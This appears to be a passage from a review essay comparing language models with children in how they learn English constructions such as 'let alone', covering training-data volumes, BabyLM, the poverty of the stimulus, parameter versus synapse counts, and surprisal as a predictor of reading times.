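An item counted as correct if the preference was stronger after *let alone* than after *or*. For example, if a statement that tiny rocks are harder to lift has a surprisal of 20 after *let alone* and a statement that they are easier to lift has a surprisal of 17, the preference is 3. If the surprisals after *or* are 19 and 17, the preference is 2, so the construction has added 1. Chance accuracy is 50%.

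Of the 36 models tested, most of those with fewer than about 400 million parameters did no better than chance, but some larger ones did very well. The scores below are averages over the four constructions. Encoders work like BERT, and decoders like GPT.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 66.9% |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 93.3% |
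| Ettin encoder | 1 billion | 71.9% |
| Ettin decoder | 1 billion | 92.2% |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | 63.1% |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 80.1% |

A high score shows that the construction pushed the model's predictions in the right direction, but not that the model would have answered a question correctly. World knowledge might also have amplified the effect. Scivetti and colleagues addressed this second possibility by reversing the scale. *I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one* implies, oddly, that the tiny rock is harder to lift. Pythia-12b, a 12-billion-parameter model and one of the three best in the study, learned to shift its predictions towards the odd conclusion, though less reliably than towards a sensible one. The two Ettin models they followed through training relied more on plausibility.

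Pythia-12b is a base model, trained to predict text but given no post-training, so its performance is evidence that predicting text can teach a model something about the meaning of rare constructions. For *let alone* and related constructions, two suggestions that Weissweiler and colleagues made in 2022 no longer look right: that text might give models no chance to learn how a construction applies, and that models of this type might be unable to represent its meaning.

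Pythia-12b learned the form of these constructions long before their meaning, and its BLiMP score had levelled off before it began to score above chance on meaning. Improvements on meaning correlated moderately with improvements in knowledge of physical relations, but almost not at all with improvements on form.

This delay fits poorly with the idea that models learn form and meaning together, as construction grammar says people do. But the tests of form and meaning make different demands, so the delay need not mean that the two are separate in the model. A person might also notice that *let alone* follows a negative before they could use a sentence containing it to work out which of two rocks is heavier.

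Human-scale models failed this test too, even though it used natural contrasts. Poor test sentences therefore cannot be the only reason they failed with sunglasses.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers test models. A large chatbot can answer a question about a sentence, but a small model may not understand the instructions, so researchers compare the probabilities it gives to different sentences. Both methods can distort the results. Zhou and colleagues found that models favoured *yes* in some prompts and did better when they had to choose between two explanations. In the test of unusual words, giving GPT-3.5 three examples raised its score from 60% to 79%, so it probably failed partly because the task was unfamiliar. Comparing probabilities avoids that problem, but the results depend on the exact wording. For example, a model may give a sentence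 a higher probability because it contains *easier*, which is a more common word than *harder*.

In the 2026 study by Scivetti and colleagues, larger models generally scored higher, but the 400-million-parameter Ettin encoder beat OPT, which is several years older and more than 16 times its size. Oba and Sugawara compared models trained on different amounts of text. Increasing the amount from 50 billion to 300 billion tokens made little difference, but increasing it from 300 billion to a trillion improved scores on every construction. Post-training improved Llama 3.1's scores on patterns such as the ditransitive but lowered them on *let alone* and the comparative correlative.

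Some models are trained on far more examples of a rare construction than others. *Let alone* occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text, close to its rate in the human-scale text. But 300 billion tokens of this kind of training text would contain more than 800,000 examples, compared with fewer than 300 in one pass through the human-scale text.

GPT-4o and o1 are both from 2024, and their failures may not apply to newer models. GPT-5 has since interpreted most of the constructions in CxMP, but these do not include the one in *I bought the apples fresh*, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 would still confuse depictives with resultatives. The older scores show only that some models could interpret a familiar pattern without distinguishing it from another that looks the same.

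### Between parroting and reasoning

Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks*, propose that context-directed extrapolation explains this mixture of success and failure. In their account, the context in a prompt activates relevant patterns from training, called priors, and the model extends these to the case at hand. They reject both the view that models are "stochastic parrots", which only produce likely sequences of words, and the view that models reason as people do.

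One of their examples is a prompt that gives *1 + 3 = 5* and *7 + 12 = 20* and then leaves *8 + 3* unfinished. A base model can work out that each answer is one too high and reply *12*. It needs such examples, whereas a model trained to follow instructions can often do the task from a description alone.

Invented words provide better evidence against parroting. If a prompt defines *to plest* as to be scared of something, and then says that councillors refused demonstrators a permit because *they plested violence*, models can work out that *they* refers to the councillors, even though the models have never seen the verb before. Bonial, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also taught GPT-4o the invented idiom *winking at pringles*, meaning to indulge in frivolity. It could then judge that "a meeting where everyone is winking at a bunch of chips" would probably not be productive.

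Models do much worse when a sentence pattern is the only clue to meaning. Oba and Sugawara replaced the nouns and verbs in four constructions with invented words and tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Its scores dropped sharply but stayed slightly above chance. In a 2006 experiment by Edward Kako, people did find meaning in sentences such as *The rom gorped the blickit to the dax*. His participants did a different task, so the two results cannot precisely measure the gap between people and models. They still fit the extrapolation account, because *gorped*, unlike a definition in the prompt, gives a model no familiar words to work from.

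The account also fits the confusion over *I bought the apples fresh*. Resultatives are common, so a model extends their meaning to a rarer pattern with the same form. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial contrast this with full generalisation, in which a speaker who has heard *Mommy made me mad* can eventually understand *The dog barked me awake*.

It is less clear that models differ from people in depending on their training. Usage-based linguists say that people also extend patterns they have heard, and that frequent patterns have more influence. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial themselves point out that children begin with the examples they hear most. Models and people would then differ only in how far they can move from familiar cases.

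The account is also hard to test unless researchers can say in advance which priors are relevant. Otherwise, they can explain any result after the fact by saying that the model did or did not have suitable priors. Open training data allow a partial check. *Never mind* occurs in Olmo 3's training text only about a fifth as often as *let alone*, and in a sample of American English, fewer than a third of the uses of *never mind* were the relevant construction. Yet Olmo 3 scored 84% on *never mind* and 80% on *let alone*, so the number of direct examples does not predict success by itself. The model may have learned from related constructions, but the account would need to specify which ones count.

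Their case against parroting also depends on defining it narrowly, as producing the statistically most likely next token given the immediate input. They concede that for base models this is indistinguishable in practice from context-directed extrapolation. The useful question is how far a model's predictions extend beyond familiar examples, which the tests of constructions can help measure.

### The objection from formal semantics

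Formal semanticists use logic to describe meaning, and by their standards all these tests require too little. They hold that knowing what a sentence means is knowing what the world would have to be like for it to be true. The meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine this for every sentence, even one nobody has said before. Goodale and Mascarenhas apply a related standard to single words in their lion example. A model that prefers *easier* to *harder* after *let alone* has identified one consequence of the sentence but may not have determined what would make the whole sentence true.

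The first part of the demand, connecting sentences to the world, raises the problem of reference again, which no text-only test can settle. The second part, combining meanings, is a question about inference, which researchers can test with constructions inside more complex sentences.

Such tests need a theory of what the complex sentence means. Zhou and colleagues gave models sentences such as *It was not so big that it fell over* and asked whether the thing fell over. GPT-4 gave the expected answer, *no*, only 5% of the time. But the sentence arguably means only that the thing's size did not make it fall, so something else might have knocked it over. *Uncertain* would then be a reasonable answer, and a low score would partly reflect a disagreement about how to interpret the negation.

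Construction grammar can accept the idea that meanings combine. It holds that sentence patterns also contribute meaning, so *let alone* should make the same contribution wherever it occurs. Suppose a listener is told that "nobody who couldn't lift the red box, let alone the blue box, won a prize" and that Ann won one. A listener who combines the parts correctly can conclude that the blue box is heavier and that Ann could lift the red one, but can't tell whether she could lift the blue one.

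## How much language models and children are exposed to

Human-scale models trained on about 100 million words learned the form of *let alone* but not its meaning. The models that did learn its meaning had far more text than any English speaker needs. How much this difference matters depends on its size and on what the extra text teaches. The figures people usually quote for models and for children both need correcting.

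### Counting a child's words

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues write in their handbook chapter that children are exposed to between 10 and 100 million tokens, citing 1992 work by the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley. They give no age, and the range is wide enough to cover both a toddler and a teenager.

More recent estimates use larger sets of recordings. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses a figure of about 13,000 words a day, from Gilkerson and colleagues' 2017 analysis of day-long recordings, which comes to 19 million words in a child's first four years. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) bases its estimate on hand-made transcripts for 42 children, who typically heard 1,537 words an hour of speech addressed to them. If a child is awake for 12 hours a day, that comes to about 561,000 words a month, or 6.7 million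 a year. A child one standard deviation above this typical level hears 1.71 times as much.

These rates give the ages at which a child would reach each end of the chapter's range:

| Estimate | Words a year | Age at 10 million | Age at 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long recordings | 4.7 million | 2 years | 21 years |
| Transcripts, typical child | 6.7 million | 18 months | 15 years |
| Transcripts, one standard deviation below | 3.9 million | 2½ years | 25 years |
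| Transcripts, one standard deviation above | 11.5 million | 10 months | 9 years |

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) points out that Gilkerson and colleagues counted all the speech around a child, including speech the child only overheard. Their estimate should therefore be higher than the one for speech addressed to the child, but it is lower. One possible reason is that adults talk more per hour during the sessions researchers choose to transcribe than over a whole day.

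Such estimates also depend on assumptions about things nobody measured. Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, converted older studies into common units by assuming 9 waking hours a day and 400 milliseconds per word, and warned readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". Assuming 9 waking hours instead of 12 lowers the estimate from transcripts to 5 million words a year. The estimates could well be off by a factor of two, but that would hardly affect a comparison with models trained on thousands of times as many words.

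The ages in the last column are even rougher, because they are calculated as if teenagers heard words at the same rate as small children and never read. The early years are a better comparison for grammar, because most three-year-olds already speak largely grammatical sentences. By that age, a typical child has heard about 14 million words by one estimate and 20 million by the other. The usual limit of 100 million words for a human-scale model is therefore generous.

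### Counting a model's words

The handbook chapter gives the size of the training text as about 8 billion tokens for BERT and 410 billion for GPT-3, but neither figure matches the models' own papers. *BERT* (2018) reports using 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion of Wikipedia, or 3.3 billion in all. By the rule of thumb that three English words make four tokens, this is about 4.4 billion tokens, a little over half the chapter's figure.

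*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) states that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which is about 225 billion words. These tokens came from five collections of text that together contain about 499 billion. The largest collection, a filtered crawl of the web, contains 410 billion.

Many developers no longer publish the size of their training data, but Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, a family of open models released in 2025. The table compares four models with a toddler who has heard 10 million words and a teenager who has heard 100 million.

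| Model | Words of training text | Times the toddler's | Times the teenager's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 3.3 billion | 330 | 33 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 225 billion | 22,500 | 2,250 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | about 1 trillion | 105,000 | 10,500 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | about 27 trillion | 2.7 million | 270,000 |

The Qwen3 figure is the least certain, because the model's training text covers 119 languages and the rule of thumb is for English. The figure for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, is based on the 1.4 trillion tokens reported in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023).

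In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated that models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children, which fits the models of the time. In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Lidz and Howitt, the linguists who argued from syntactic islands, contrast a toddler's 450 days of language with a model's 450 million years. At 6.7 million words a year, a child would need about 4 million years to hear as many words as Qwen3 was trained on. Lidz and Howitt's figure would require more than a hundred times as much text.

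Counting words of text also leaves out repetition. Google trained BERT on the same 3.3 billion words about 40 times, so the model processed over 100 billion words. GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the web crawl. Children hear the same phrases and stories repeatedly, but each time from a living speaker in a slightly different situation.

### Grammar before world knowledge

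Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues answer the objection about the quantity of training data by citing a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, who trained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words. According to the chapter, the models needed only 10 to 100 million words to capture grammatical and semantic information effectively, but many more to acquire world knowledge and common sense.

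If most of a model's training text teaches it about the world, the ratios in the table greatly overstate how much more text it needs than a child does to learn a language. A child learns that rocks are heavy by picking them up, whereas a model has to learn it from text. The chapter cites Linzen and Baroni for a similar point, that children have sensory experience and caregivers who direct their attention, so a direct comparison is unfair to both children and models.

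The study is less helpful on the meaning of constructions. Some of its tests used classifiers trained on a model's internal states, which can find information that the model does not use. Models also learned the meaning of *let alone* well after its form, as their knowledge of physical relations improved. The amount of text a person encounters may therefore be enough to learn much of the form of English but too little to learn what some constructions mean, because those meanings draw on knowledge of the world.

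More text also seems to change how a model organises sentences. The chapter describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022), who adapted a task in which people sort sentences into groups. Someone who knows little English tends to put *Anna threw the ball* with *Chris threw Linda the pencil*, because both contain *threw*. A more advanced learner tends to group sentences by their pattern. Models trained on more text likewise relied more on the pattern and less on the verb, which fits construction grammar.

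### The BabyLM challenges

In the BabyLM Challenge, which has run since 2023, researchers compete to train the best model on a limited number of words. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. Other tracks add images, let a small model learn by interacting with a larger one, or use several languages. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) explains that the organisers want cheaper ways of training models and better scientific models of how people learn.

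The first challenge drew more than 30 entries. On the challenge's own tests, the winners, which used a refined version of BERT's design, outscored models trained on trillions of words. This is strong evidence that much of what those tests measure can be learned without internet-scale text. The winners still do not match large models in general, since 100 million words of training text do not cover most of the things people ask a chatbot about.

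Many teams in that first year ordered their text from simple to complex to imitate how a child's experience develops, but this rarely helped. The most successful entries changed the model's design or training objective in ways that had little to do with child psychology. In 2024 the winning model combined BERT's method of predicting hidden words with GPT's method of predicting the next one. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that a 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track changed which words it hid as training went on.

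The limit on words does not limit computation, and in 2024 entries that used more computation tended to score higher. The standard rules now allow ten passes through the text, so a model in the larger track may process a billion words. Repeated passes are reasonable for testing how much information a text contains, but they make training a less convincing simulation of childhood, because children cannot hear all their language input ten times.

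The tests now cover more than grammar. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists tests for the 2026 challenge that include world knowledge, the properties of everyday concepts, and keeping track of objects as they move during a story. Two further measures compare models with people directly. One checks whether the words a model gives low probability are those that slow readers down, and the other checks whether it learns words in the same order as children. A model can do well on grammatical minimal pairs and poorly on these measures, so the 2025 challenge ranked entries separately for performance on language tasks and for similarity to people.

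For construction grammar, the most relevant follow-up is *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025), by Rozner, Weissweiler and Cory Shain. They applied their earlier method, which found constructions in RoBERTa's predictions for hidden words, to models from the 2024 challenge. These models had also learned a range of constructions, including some that look alike on the surface. The models that represented constructions better tended to do better on the challenge's tests. These results answer the worry that RoBERTa succeeded only because it was trained on so much text. Like the experiments with *a beautiful five days*, however, the study mostly tests which words a construction allows, not what it means.

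### What children hear

A hundred million words of encyclopedia text would be unlike the language children hear. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, sentences in CHILDES, the main archive of conversations with children, averaged 4.5 tokens, compared with 15.1 in the models' training text. Speech to children also has a smaller vocabulary and simpler structures.

Little transcribed speech of this kind is available for training models. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) used about 5 million words spoken by Americans to children up to the age of six. This collection combines recordings of many families but contains less speech than a typical child hears in a year. The organisers of the first BabyLM Challenge therefore had to fill most of their corpus with other material, and only about 40% of the corpus was intended or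 suitable for children. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) later built a collection with a higher share of transcribed speech, 75% in the versions of up to 50 million words, and added simplified writing to stand in for shared reading and other media.

Most of this work is on English. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) collects suitable training text for many languages, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a multilingual challenge. Researchers who trained such models for isiXhosa, a South African language, found the work hard because there is no public collection of isiXhosa speech to children. Until more such collections exist, claims about what models can learn from human-scale text apply mainly to English.

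Simpler language may not be easier to learn from. Usage-based linguists have shown that children hear many fragments, questions and commands, and comparatively few complete statements. In a 2025 study of German, Bunzeck, Zarrieß and Daniel Duran trained small models on text with varying proportions of these utterance types. The proportions made little difference to how the models developed or to their final performance, though complex utterances helped somewhat with grammar and fragments helped with recognising words.

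The German result counts against a simple version of the idea that parents' speech is specially designed to teach grammar. The mixture may still matter to children. A model can learn little about sentence structure from a fragment such as *more milk?*, but a child who hears it while someone holds up a carton can learn what *milk* means.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald that the richness of experience can matter as much as its amount. He cites an experiment in which artificial agents learned to follow language either by acting in a three-dimensional environment or from flat pictures of the same scenes. Although the tasks were the same, the agents that acted in the environment generalised much better to new combinations of words. On this view, children may need fewer words than language models partly because each word comes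 with more varied information.

Written text helps a model by separating words with spaces and spelling each one consistently, while a child has to find words in continuous sound produced by many different voices. But the child can use intonation and pauses, which transcripts mostly omit. Word counts ignore these differences, so even an exact ratio of a model's word count to a child's would not measure how much more information the model receives.

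### The poverty of the stimulus

Long before language models, Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is too limited to account for what they come to know. His argument from the poverty of the stimulus runs roughly as follows:

1. Children reliably arrive at a certain generalisation about their language.
2. The sentences they hear fit other generalisations just as well, or contain too few relevant examples to decide between them.
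3. Something in the child must therefore favour the generalisation that children reach.

Generative linguists add that at least part of this innate preference is specific to language. In 2023, Steven Piantadosi claimed that language models refute Chomsky's approach because they learn grammar without any such built-in preference.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that the models have not faced the problem Chomsky raised. A child hears at most about 10 million words a year and at age three usually has a vocabulary of under a thousand, yet largely follows the grammar of its community. Linguists want to explain this feat, and a system trained on thousands of times as much text does not explain it.

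Kodner and colleagues also appeal to mathematical results showing that no method can learn every language a computer could generate, from any kind of data, within practical limits of time and text. A learner must therefore consider a narrower range of languages, count on receiving helpful data, or use more data and computation. They conclude that if a model ever learns from as little data as a child does, it will be because it has suitable biases, and they ask what those would be if not a form of Universal Grammar, the innate knowledge of language that Chomsky proposed.

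The mathematics supports the need for some bias, which Futrell and Mahowald accept, but it does not settle whether that bias is specific to language. The soft preference for simple patterns that they favour might also help with vision or music. The disagreement is partly about what to call Universal Grammar. Kodner and colleagues use the term for almost any bias that makes language learnable, while Futrell and Mahowald reserve it for a bias specific to language.

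Experiments can show whether a particular model has a bias like a child's. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, tested yes-or-no questions, a standard example in this debate. To turn *The dog that is barking is hungry* into a question, an English speaker moves the second *is* to the front, because it belongs to the main clause:

- *Is the dog that is barking hungry?*
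- *Is the dog that barking is hungry?*

The second version comes from a simpler rule that moves whichever *is* comes first. For shorter sentences such as *The dog is hungry*, the two rules give the same result. Children between three and five make many mistakes with the longer questions, but they very rarely make this one. Models trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children preferred sentences that followed a rule based on word order.

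Yedetore and colleagues used Hart and Risley's estimate that American children hear 10 to 33 million words by age three, which put their training text of 8.5 million words near the bottom of the range. By the 2026 estimate, 8.5 million words is about 15 months of speech, and the children in the comparison would typically have heard 20 to 34 million, more than twice as much as the models. The experiment is good evidence that these networks did not begin with a child's preference for sentence structure over word order. It does not show whether they would have acquired that preference from three or four times as much speech, or from speech they could connect to a situation.

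In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, the linguist Roni Katzir (2023) gives an example of a grammatical restriction that language models failed to follow, although they had more text than any child. English speakers can say *the book that Ann bought and Tom reviewed*, where both verbs are missing their object, but not *the book that Ann bought and Tom reviewed the film*, where only the first verb is. John Ross described this restriction in 1967. When Katzir asked GPT-4 in 2023 to choose between two sentences of this kind, it chose the ungrammatical one. Four earlier models that he and two colleagues had tested also failed.

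A chatbot's opinion about a sentence is weak evidence of what it knows, which is why other researchers compared probabilities instead. Katzir also expects that later models might do better, but says this would not affect his point that a model and a person learn different things from the same amount of language. If children acquire Ross's restriction from a few tens of millions of words and a model needs trillions, the two have different biases, however well the model eventually does.

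Futrell and Mahowald largely concede this. They write that a form of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is "still alive", since models do not learn from the same amount and kind of data as children. But they deny that innate grammar is known to explain the difference. Researchers have built hierarchical sentence structure into neural networks, which made learning somewhat more efficient but came nowhere near closing the gap. Better general learning methods, or information from sight and sound, might do more. Futrell and Mahowald add that generative linguists have yet to produce a working system that learns a language from a child's input.

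An experiment by Tom McCoy and colleagues lends some support to both sides. They trained a network on many artificial languages allowed by a generative theory of how languages form syllables. The network then learned the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, whereas a standard network needed 20,000. The right bias can evidently replace a great deal of data. But this bias came from training, and the network could still learn languages that the theory rules out if it had many more examples. The experiment dealt only with syllables, which are far simpler than sentences, though McCoy reports similar work on syntax.

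Shortly before the first BabyLM Challenge, Kodner and colleagues doubted that anyone would invest much in learning from small amounts of text, because the field had always progressed by using more. The challenge has since run every year and produced steady improvements, while commercial models have kept growing, as Kodner and colleagues predicted. Their warning that models can pass grammar tests by using shortcuts has held up better than that doubt, and it applies to parts of BLiMP, which BabyLM uses.

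### Differences that more efficient learning would not remove

In *Beyond the data gap*, a further commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, the psychologists Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman argue that even if a model trained on 20 million words spoke as well as a three-year-old, it could differ from a child in three ways.

Children can create language that nobody taught them. Deaf children who have no contact with a sign language invent gesture systems, called homesign, that have more structure than their hearing relatives' gestures. When a school in Nicaragua brought deaf children together, they developed a shared sign language, and each new group of pupils added structure that the previous group's signing lacked. A language model learns to reproduce the statistics of its training text. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman acknowledge that simple artificial agents can develop basic codes when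 they have to cooperate, but they doubt that models could match what even a single child creates.

Children and models also learn in a different order. Children's first words are mainly names for concrete objects, and words such as *of* and *the* come late although they are the most frequent. Early in training, models mostly produce *the*, commas and full stops. They then produce complicated grammatical sentences well before these make sense, whereas children communicate with single words before they combine any. The 2026 study with the newer estimate of children's input also found that children's word learning speeds up with experience, so that the same amount of speech later teaches them more words, while the models showed no such acceleration. If that is right, no single ratio can express the difference in efficiency, because the difference changes with the child's age.

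People's ability to learn a new grammar declines around puberty, whereas learning one language makes the next easier for models. Researchers have produced something like a human critical period in models, but only by making a network's parameters harder to change partway through training. This is more like a brain maturing than an effect of experience.

These are real differences, though they do not all point to innate grammar. What children can see and want obviously explains the order of their first words, and this explanation could not apply to a model without eyes or wants. Homesign is harder to explain without innate grammar, because its structure must come from something other than the child's input. It might come from a specific capacity for language, or from general habits of thought combined with a need to communicate. *A promise of LLMs*, another commentary in the same collection,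 also stresses that children make irregular input more regular, but presents this as a goal for future models and expresses hope that they will achieve it.

### From learning differently to not understanding

Children and language models very likely learn differently. They need different amounts of language and learn things in a different order, and children can add structure of their own. Katzir's conclusion that models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition is reasonable for the models he discusses.

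How much text a model needs is a separate question from whether it understands what it has learned. One student may need a thousand exercises to learn the algebra that another learns from ten, and they may end up understanding it equally well. But if the thousand exercises included most of the exam questions, a teacher would have reason to doubt that the slower student's correct answers showed understanding. Similarly, a model's correct answers are weaker evidence of understanding when it was trained on a vast amount of text, because that text may have included something similar. Researchers can address this by training the model on less text or by testing it on what it cannot have seen, such as sentences with invented words or a construction they removed from its training text.

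How much the quantity of text matters also depends on the kind of understanding. The gap between models trained on human-scale amounts of text and those trained on far more is modest for grammatical form but much wider for the inferences that constructions support, where human-scale models have so far failed. If Bender and Koller are right that text leaves out what connects words to the world and to people's purposes, a model trained on 27 trillion words would grasp reference and speakers' intentions no better than one trained on a child's 20 million.

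## Model size compared with the human brain

Models that learn what *let alone* means usually have more parameters and more training text than those that learn only its form. Some linguists think that models have too many parameters to explain anything. Katzir writes in a footnote that a model with about 100 billion parameters is unlikely to be insightful, and that "one might simply use a living child as a model". He bases his case instead on what models fail to learn.

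Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues respond to concerns about model size by pointing out that even large models have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. This doesn't answer Katzir's doubt that anything so complicated can serve as an explanation, because a model is no easier to understand if the brain is more complicated still. A better answer is that a large model can be a useful experimental subject even if it is a poor theory, because researchers can do things to it that they can't do to a child. For example, Misra and Mahowald deleted every example of *a beautiful five days* they could find from their models' training text.

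### Counting synapses and parameters

The handbook chapter puts the human figure at about 150 trillion synapses and cites Tang and colleagues. Their study, *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), actually gives an average of 164 trillion, based on samples from the brains of five young men. It covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The figure of 150 trillion, also for the neocortex, appears in *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003). Dividing it by the size of a model gives these ratios:

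| Model | Parameters | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base (2018) | 110 million | 1.4 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 860 |
| Kimi K2 (2025), in total | 1 trillion | 150 |
| Kimi K2, active for each token | 32 billion | 4,700 |

Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has two entries because it consists of many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It uses about 3% of its parameters at a time.

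Estimates for the brain vary. Goldberg gives roughly 60 trillion connections for the whole brain, which cannot be right if the neocortex alone has 150 trillion. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, lists 360 trillion, with a note that the number of synapses per neuron behind this estimate does not appear in the paper supposed to contain it. Even the lowest of these figures is 60 times the number of parameters in Kimi K2.

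The gap is shrinking, however. Kimi K2 has about 9,000 times as many parameters as BERT base, and further growth by a factor of 150 would close the gap. We have no reason to expect a model to become more like a person just by reaching 150 trillion parameters, so the present gap is little evidence that models are unlike people.

### Imitating one neuron

A unit in an artificial network typically multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Biological neurons do more than this. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) investigated how much more in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* by training artificial networks to imitate a biological neuron.

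"Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks" begins with a textbook simplification of a neuron, which adds up incoming signals, gradually loses the total, and fires if it reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated this almost perfectly. The paper then turns to a detailed computer simulation of a cell from a rat's cortex, whose branches process signals before passing them on. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer failed to imitate this cell, however wide or deep the researchers made them. A network designed to find patterns over time, with seven layers of 128 channels each, predicted the cell's firing to the millisecond and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in its voltage.

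*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) found that an artificial neural network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the behavior of one simulated cortical neuron. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, whose response to a signal depends on the voltage across the neuron's membrane. Without these receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

These results suggest that imitating one synapse takes many parameters, but the number depends on the network used. The seven-layer network had 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, and the simulated cell had 1,278 inputs, which gives about 7,200 parameters per input. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulation with a network whose memory fades slowly, as a neuron's does.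 They needed about 53,000 parameters, or 8,000 (about six per input) in a version that first groups neighbouring inputs into branches.

At six parameters per synapse, the neocortex would correspond to nearly a quadrillion parameters, and at 7,200 to more than a thousand times as many. Neither is a serious estimate of how large a model would have to be to match a brain, because a cell's exact firing times may involve detail that contributes nothing to thought. Predicting the path of a falling leaf might also take a large network, though the leaf isn't solving a problem. *In the Spotlight*, a summary from ELSC, the brain-research centre where Beniaguev and colleagues worked, also leaves open which of a neuron's capabilities the brain uses.

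Parameters also work differently from synapses. After training, a parameter normally keeps its value, and the model reuses it for every token it sends through that part of the network, whereas a synapse connects two particular cells and changes strength with use. The neocortex also handles sight, touch and movement, so most of its synapses presumably do little for language. If one in a hundred served language (a figure chosen only for illustration), that would leave 1.5 trillion, close to Kimi K2's total number of parameters. But those parameters also hold facts about the world, programming languages and much else, so this comparison would not be fair either.

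### Size and generalisation

Critics who compare neural networks to Ptolemy's epicycles are right that a system with enough parameters can fit anything, but it doesn't follow, as they suspect, that the system learns nothing general. In a 2017 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned labels to photographs, and standard image-recognition networks memorised them. When the researchers trained the same kinds of network on the correct labels, the networks also did well on new photographs, even though they had room to memorise the training set.

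The argument would also apply more strongly to people than to models. GPT-3 has a little over one parameter for every two tokens it was trained on. A person with 150 trillion synapses who has heard 100 million words has 1.5 million synapses for every word, or 15,000 if only one synapse in a hundred serves language. If having so many adjustable connections ruled out real generalisation, children could not learn grammar.

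A model's size can be evidence that it is not relying on stored answers. *I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one* has places for a verb, a noun and two adjectives. With a thousand candidates for each place, there are a trillion such sentences, many of them silly. That is about 80 times the number of parameters in Pythia-12b, one of the best models in the 2026 tests by Scivetti and colleagues, so the model cannot store a separate answer for each sentence. Its method may still be shallow, but the same method has to work for many sentences.

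Larger models generally did better in those tests. But developers often train larger models on more text, so it is hard to tell from finished models how much the extra parameters contributed.

### Size and reading times

Larger models are less like people in one well-studied respect. Readers spend less time on predictable words, and a model's surprisal, its measure of how unexpected a word is, helps to predict reading times. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites evidence for this from eleven languages. Researchers usually start by predicting reading times from simple properties such as word length, then add a model's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves. In earlier studies, models that were better at predicting the next word generally also predicted reading times better.

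From about 2022, studies of larger models found the opposite. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 models with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. It used reading times from 181 people who read stories one word at a time and eye movements from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. In all three families of models, the fit became worse with each increase in size. The larger models' surprisal underpredicted how much readers slowed down at nouns and adjectives, and especially at names.

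Larger models' poorer fit to human reading times depends on how much text they have learned from as well as on their size. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) followed eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, that had learned from the same text in the same order. Most fitted best after about 2 billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, the larger models fitted worse without exception. Some models smaller than these eight also fitted poorly because they had too few parameters to learn what readers expect. Even the 2 billion tokens that gave the best fit are about 15 times as many words as a teenager has heard.

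*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejects the explanation that the large models had seen the test passages during training. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, reports that the effect persisted in models whose training text researchers had filtered to exclude the passages.

Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that models know and remember too much. Many readers do not know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, so *Tupelo* surprises them at the end of a sentence about his birthplace. A large model has probably learned the fact and predicts the word. This would explain why names are a problem and why the problem grows with size and training. Oh and Linzen also blame the models' nearly perfect memory of the text so far, which depends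 on design as much as size.

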